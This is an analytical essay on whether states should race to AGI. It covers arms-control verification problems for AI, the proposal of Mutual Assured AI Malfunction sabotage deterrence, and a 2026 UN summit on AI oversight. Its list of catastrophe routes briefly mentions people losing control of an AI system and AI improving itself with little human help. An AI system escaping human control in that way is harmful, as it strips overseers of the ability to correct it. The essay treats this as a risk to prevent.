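Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. By racing they mean making speed the main aim of AI policy, in order to reach AGI before anyone else. People who favour this usually believe that AGI is coming soon, that the first state to control it could dominate all the others, and that a rival is already trying. The argument against them has four premises:

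- Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, even for the winner.
- Winning is worth less than it looks.
- A rival may not be racing, and is less likely to start if one's own country holds back.
- Governments have safer ways to keep a rival from dominating them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or an equally bad outcome. People might lose control of an AI system, or someone might use an obedient one to seize power. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks might bring down institutions, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they cannot take it back. Better engineering could prevent the loss of control, but preventing the other dangers would also require laws, treaties and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

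Racing also hurts the engineering. If it doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. A test showing that a system is dangerous is also of little use to a government unwilling to stop.

A one-generation lead in AI may not bring dominance, and a longer lead is hard to keep. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security. Only the top level keeps out the best-funded state spies, so a rival could steal the model instead of building its own. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would also give its owner limited leverage over a nuclear-armed country, because that country could answer any serious threat with a nuclear one.

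In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many leading models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It warns that American talk of a race could provoke one, and that the United States might lose it, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. The view that no race has begun is now harder to defend for the United States than for China, since the Pentagon declared a military AI race in January 2026.

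The 2025 paper illustrates its reasoning with a game in which the payoffs change one step at a time. The last column is calculated from those payoffs and shows how likely a rival must be to hold back before a state does better by holding back too.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Rival must hold back with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
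| The racers' own view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the ranking of the outcomes seriously, but even so, the table shows where the argument is weakest. After the first three steps, racing is still never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does. The argument therefore depends on the last step, the benefits of cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to estimate how likely governments are to cooperate.

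They also mention that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, which would make the case much stronger. If so, a race between two states could be worse for each than holding back alone, and restraint would be the better choice even without the last step of the argument. The argument therefore depends more on how a government views the danger of extinction than on how it views the prize of world domination. This also makes the argument harder to extend to other weapons such as drone swarms, which neither offer world domination nor pose a serious risk of extinction.

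### The case for staying ahead

Opponents of restraint say that rivals cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Some evidence supports this. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not leave it until 2019, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons for about 20 years.

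These cases show that cheating can last a long time, but not that the United States would have been safer without the treaties. It had given up biological weapons before the ban existed, partly because it did not think it needed them. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that rivals have agreed on arms control when relations were tense as well as when they were good.

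Another argument is that a lead gives a state time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to spend more time on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a larger margin can take more precautions, which supports his point about safety.

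*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more damage than Americans could bear. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Hegseth's memorandum is evidence against that last assumption, because in it he says that the United States is ahead and still tells officials to accept more risk.

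The most serious worry is that if one state holds back, a less scrupulous state will get the weapon. An authoritarian government with superintelligence might be able to make its rule permanent. Rendall and his co-authors call this fear reasonable, but they point out that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. So the two sides may disagree more about whether a government can find out in time that its rival is certain to race than about how to treat such a rival.

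### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that disarm by the same amount can keep the same balance of power for less money. States seldom do this, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider that explanation incomplete, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

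Invented numbers can illustrate their condition for an agreement that a state has no reason to cheat on. Suppose a year of secret weapons work uses resources worth 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success, and success would leave the cheat 60 units better off than if the agreement had collapsed. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 units more than letting it collapse. The agreement ends if the work succeeds or the other side detects it.

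If t is the chance of detection in a year, cheating gains 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, and loses 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t). The state stays honest if the loss at least equals the gain, which requires t to be at least 44%. Suppose satellites would catch a cheat 20% of the time, visits to declared sites 40% and surprise visits anywhere 60%, but surprise visits would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Only surprise visits would then meet the 44% threshold, and they would be too dangerous to allow.

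Faster weapons development makes this worse. If a year of secret work has a 15% chance of success, the necessary detection rate rises to 76%. At 20%, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheating state may have the weapon before anyone can react. AI could raise the chance of success in a given year by shortening the work.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods of competition that account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries:

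- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
- During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspectors only when they thought the visits would reveal little else.
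- Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

This gives a third explanation of Iraq's behaviour, besides bluffing and confusion within the regime. The belief had a factual basis, because American intelligence used the inspection mission in the 1990s to listen to Iraqi security communications. The explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show which mattered most.

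The theory explains little about when states reach agreements, since the trade-off can stay the same for decades while agreements come and go. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic upheaval such as a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. If she is right, a government that wants limits on AI would benefit from having a proposal ready before an opportunity comes.

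### What could an inspector learn about AI?

AI is close to the worst case for this theory. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms look alike and it is used in so much of a country's economy and armed forces. Small software changes could enable a network of crop-monitoring drones to find targets. To prove that it had not made those changes, a state might have to show inspectors algorithms and data that it also uses elsewhere.

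Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant and learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors who examined a general-purpose AI model might learn something about every system that used it.

Nuclear inspectors have also had good instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutrons, with little disruption to the missile bases. An instrument like this meets both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements because it lets inspectors answer one question and reveals little else. No comparable instrument exists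 for AI. Researchers cannot yet use a model's internal workings to produce evidence of what it is doing that other experts would all accept.

The main ideas for checking a limit on AI would catch different things:

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | Large data centres, their power supply, and drone tests in the open | What the software does |
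| Tracking chips and measuring their use | A very large training run, or chips missing from a declared site | Small systems, untracked chips, and the purpose of a run |
| Inspectors with access to code, training data and logs | A banned function, or a missing step for human approval | Undeclared copies, and changes made after the visit |

Tracking chips looks like the most promising way to limit superintelligence, because the most advanced models still need enormous data centres. But it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given system halved every year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,000 within five years to keep stopping that system. The limit would then apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

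Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, suggest using tamper-resistant equipment to measure only the computing power that armed forces use for AI. This would spare civilian companies. The proposal depends on their untested guess that computing power is a more reliable indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. Russia's Lancet drone gives reason to doubt this, since it recognises targets with a small commercial computer. A state could also avoid measurement by training a military model in a civilian data centre.

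The same paper says that if armed forces used today's language models for their decisions, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because no method can verify that a model will not cause a catastrophic escalation. This goes too far. An agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions would depend on checking that nobody had connected a model to launch systems, not on predicting what the model would do. Checking this is hard, but it is a narrower problem.

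Past agreements suggest limiting things that people can see. An inspector could confirm that a nuclear bomber has a cockpit and a crew without learning how its software works, so a ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers might be practical. Limits on uncrewed nuclear torpedoes like Poseidon might also be practical, although a submarine can hide them. These limits would not cover warning software, and biological weapons would remain hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz note that decades of talks have failed to produce a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and they expect military AI to be harder.

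Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, use different chips or run on separate networks, and would deny technology to anyone who refused. Long-range missiles and space rockets became easy for outsiders to tell apart in a similar way, though by accident. They started out almost alike, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the rockets were still on open launch pads.

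Companies might join to keep their customers. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. The larger difficulty is that a state that cheats can leave the watermark off, so the watermark would identify only the weapons of honest states. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the scheme would work only if a secret lead in AI was short and brought a limited advantage. An agreement is possible in the worked example under the same two conditions, and people who favour racing doubt that either holds.

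States can give each other some help with AI safety without inspections. No state gains if a rival loses control of its own AI, so a country that finds a way to make AI safer has a reason to publish it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But in her review of nuclear precedents, Hatz cites work by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing more complex safety technology takes close cooperation and trust, because each side risks exposing secrets, which is the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

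### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that cannot inspect each other might still deter each other by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival build a system that could dominate it. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project, so all sides hold back.

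They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. Under MAIM, a state would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly corrupt its work. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building.

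MAIM has a clear advantage over an arms control treaty in that states don't have to trust each other or sign anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could slow the most advanced projects and give people time to make AI safer. They do not expect it to last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target.

#### Why sabotage deters less than nuclear weapons do

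Under mutual assured destruction, the punishment is so terrible that even a small chance of it can deter a state, whereas the main threat from sabotage is that the project will fail. Suppose a bid for dominance takes resources worth 10 and success is worth 100. If sabotage is the only danger, the bid is worth making unless the rival has at least a 90% chance of stopping it. If the bid could instead start a nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance of war is enough to make it a bad one.

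Sabotage would therefore have to be very reliable, and it is unclear whether it could be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even states at war have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage with cyberattacks. A state-backed AI project would have strong defences, and could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. The United States has an additional advantage because its AI industry is spread over many companies and sites.

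A government also cannot easily make its own project harder to attack while leaving it open to attack. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that protection deters a rival while vulnerability reassures it, so no state can maximize both deterrence and reassurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* faces this problem because, Hatz reports, it also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and securing the models against theft. A company could guard its files closely and still leave the project open to attack by keeping them in a building that a missile could reach. But making the files as secure as possible would leave a rival with mainly the most dangerous means of sabotage.

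#### Vague red lines and hidden progress

A government can be deterred only if it knows what would provoke an attack, and "a bid for superintelligence" is not a clear line. One candidate is the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly with little human help, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the heavy use of AI to write code for AI may already be an early stage of this. Two governments could easily disagree about whether someone had crossed that line. Mueller sees a drawback to precise lines too, because a rival can safely go right up to them.

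Even a clear line would be hard to monitor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly crossed it, and that intelligence services would detect a real violation 80% of the time but would also report one in 10% of cases where there was none. When they report a violation, the chance it is real is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. A state that attacked on every report would hit an innocent project more than two-thirds of the time.

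Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could go wrong. One state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system at a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threats credible, the state fires missiles at the data centre. The rival, which had done nothing it considered forbidden, then has to decide how to respond to an attack on its territory.

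Secret sabotage avoids some of this danger but is a poor way to send a message. If engineers think a training run failed because of a bug, they will fix it and start again, and their government will not know it has been warned. If the victim discovers the sabotage, it may not know who was responsible. Both are failures of communication, so a scheme that relies on sabotage would work best between rivals who already talk.

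#### Could sabotage start a war?

States have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010. Neither attack led directly to a major war, but Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The attacks also had limited success. Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort.

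A closer precedent is China's own nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking it and decided not to, although China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. This suggests that leaders would be even more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. That reluctance would make war less likely but also the threat less believable. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let the Americans go first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

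The danger would be greatest if defences against hacking became very good. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a state that feared for its survival would have to choose between using them and giving in. Taiwan adds to the risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between the United States and China.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these objections. They wanted rivals to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, so that nobody would mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war, and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favoured inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which argues that the alternatives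 are worse.

That comparison is fair, since a race also raises the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell which risk is higher. But the proposed fixes bring back the problems that sabotage was supposed to avoid. Rivals that could agree on a ladder of responses and inspect each other's data centres would already have much of an arms control agreement. Fujimoto and Benz list MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI.

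MAIM also does little about other weapons. Sabotaging any one site would not stop warning software or drone swarms, and a small biological weapons laboratory is hard to find. At best, threats of sabotage would restrain the largest AI projects for some years, and would be safest if governments used that time to negotiate a better arrangement.

### What Guterres has asked for

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reported that he suggested they start with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks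 and minimum requirements for oversight.

At the end of the summit, Guterres made a more modest call for governments to "begin discussions". He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

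Governments would first have to decide whether the framework covered weapons. The UN already has a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI, but the General Assembly limited both to non-military uses. A framework with the same limit could still affect general-purpose models, which armed forces also use, but it would not cover targeting systems or nuclear warning networks.

They would also have to define independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists things Guterres hoped countries would share, including comparable assessments, common terms and lessons from serious incidents. Governments can share all of these without letting anyone into a laboratory. Oversight in Coe and Vaynman's sense would need inspectors with a right to enter, and someone would have to decide what they could look at and who would see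 their reports.

The UN Security Council could not easily punish the United States, China or Russia for breaking the rules, since each can veto its decisions. President Macron of France suggested to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Such a requirement could put pressure on companies that want European customers, but it would have little effect on an army that builds its own systems.

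The hardest question may be what each country gives up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused because it thought the plan would make the American lead permanent. According to research cited by Hatz, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everybody else. Trump says that the United States is at least a year ahead of China in AI. A limit that froze both countries where they are would leave China behind, and an American president would find it very hard to accept one that waited for China to catch up.
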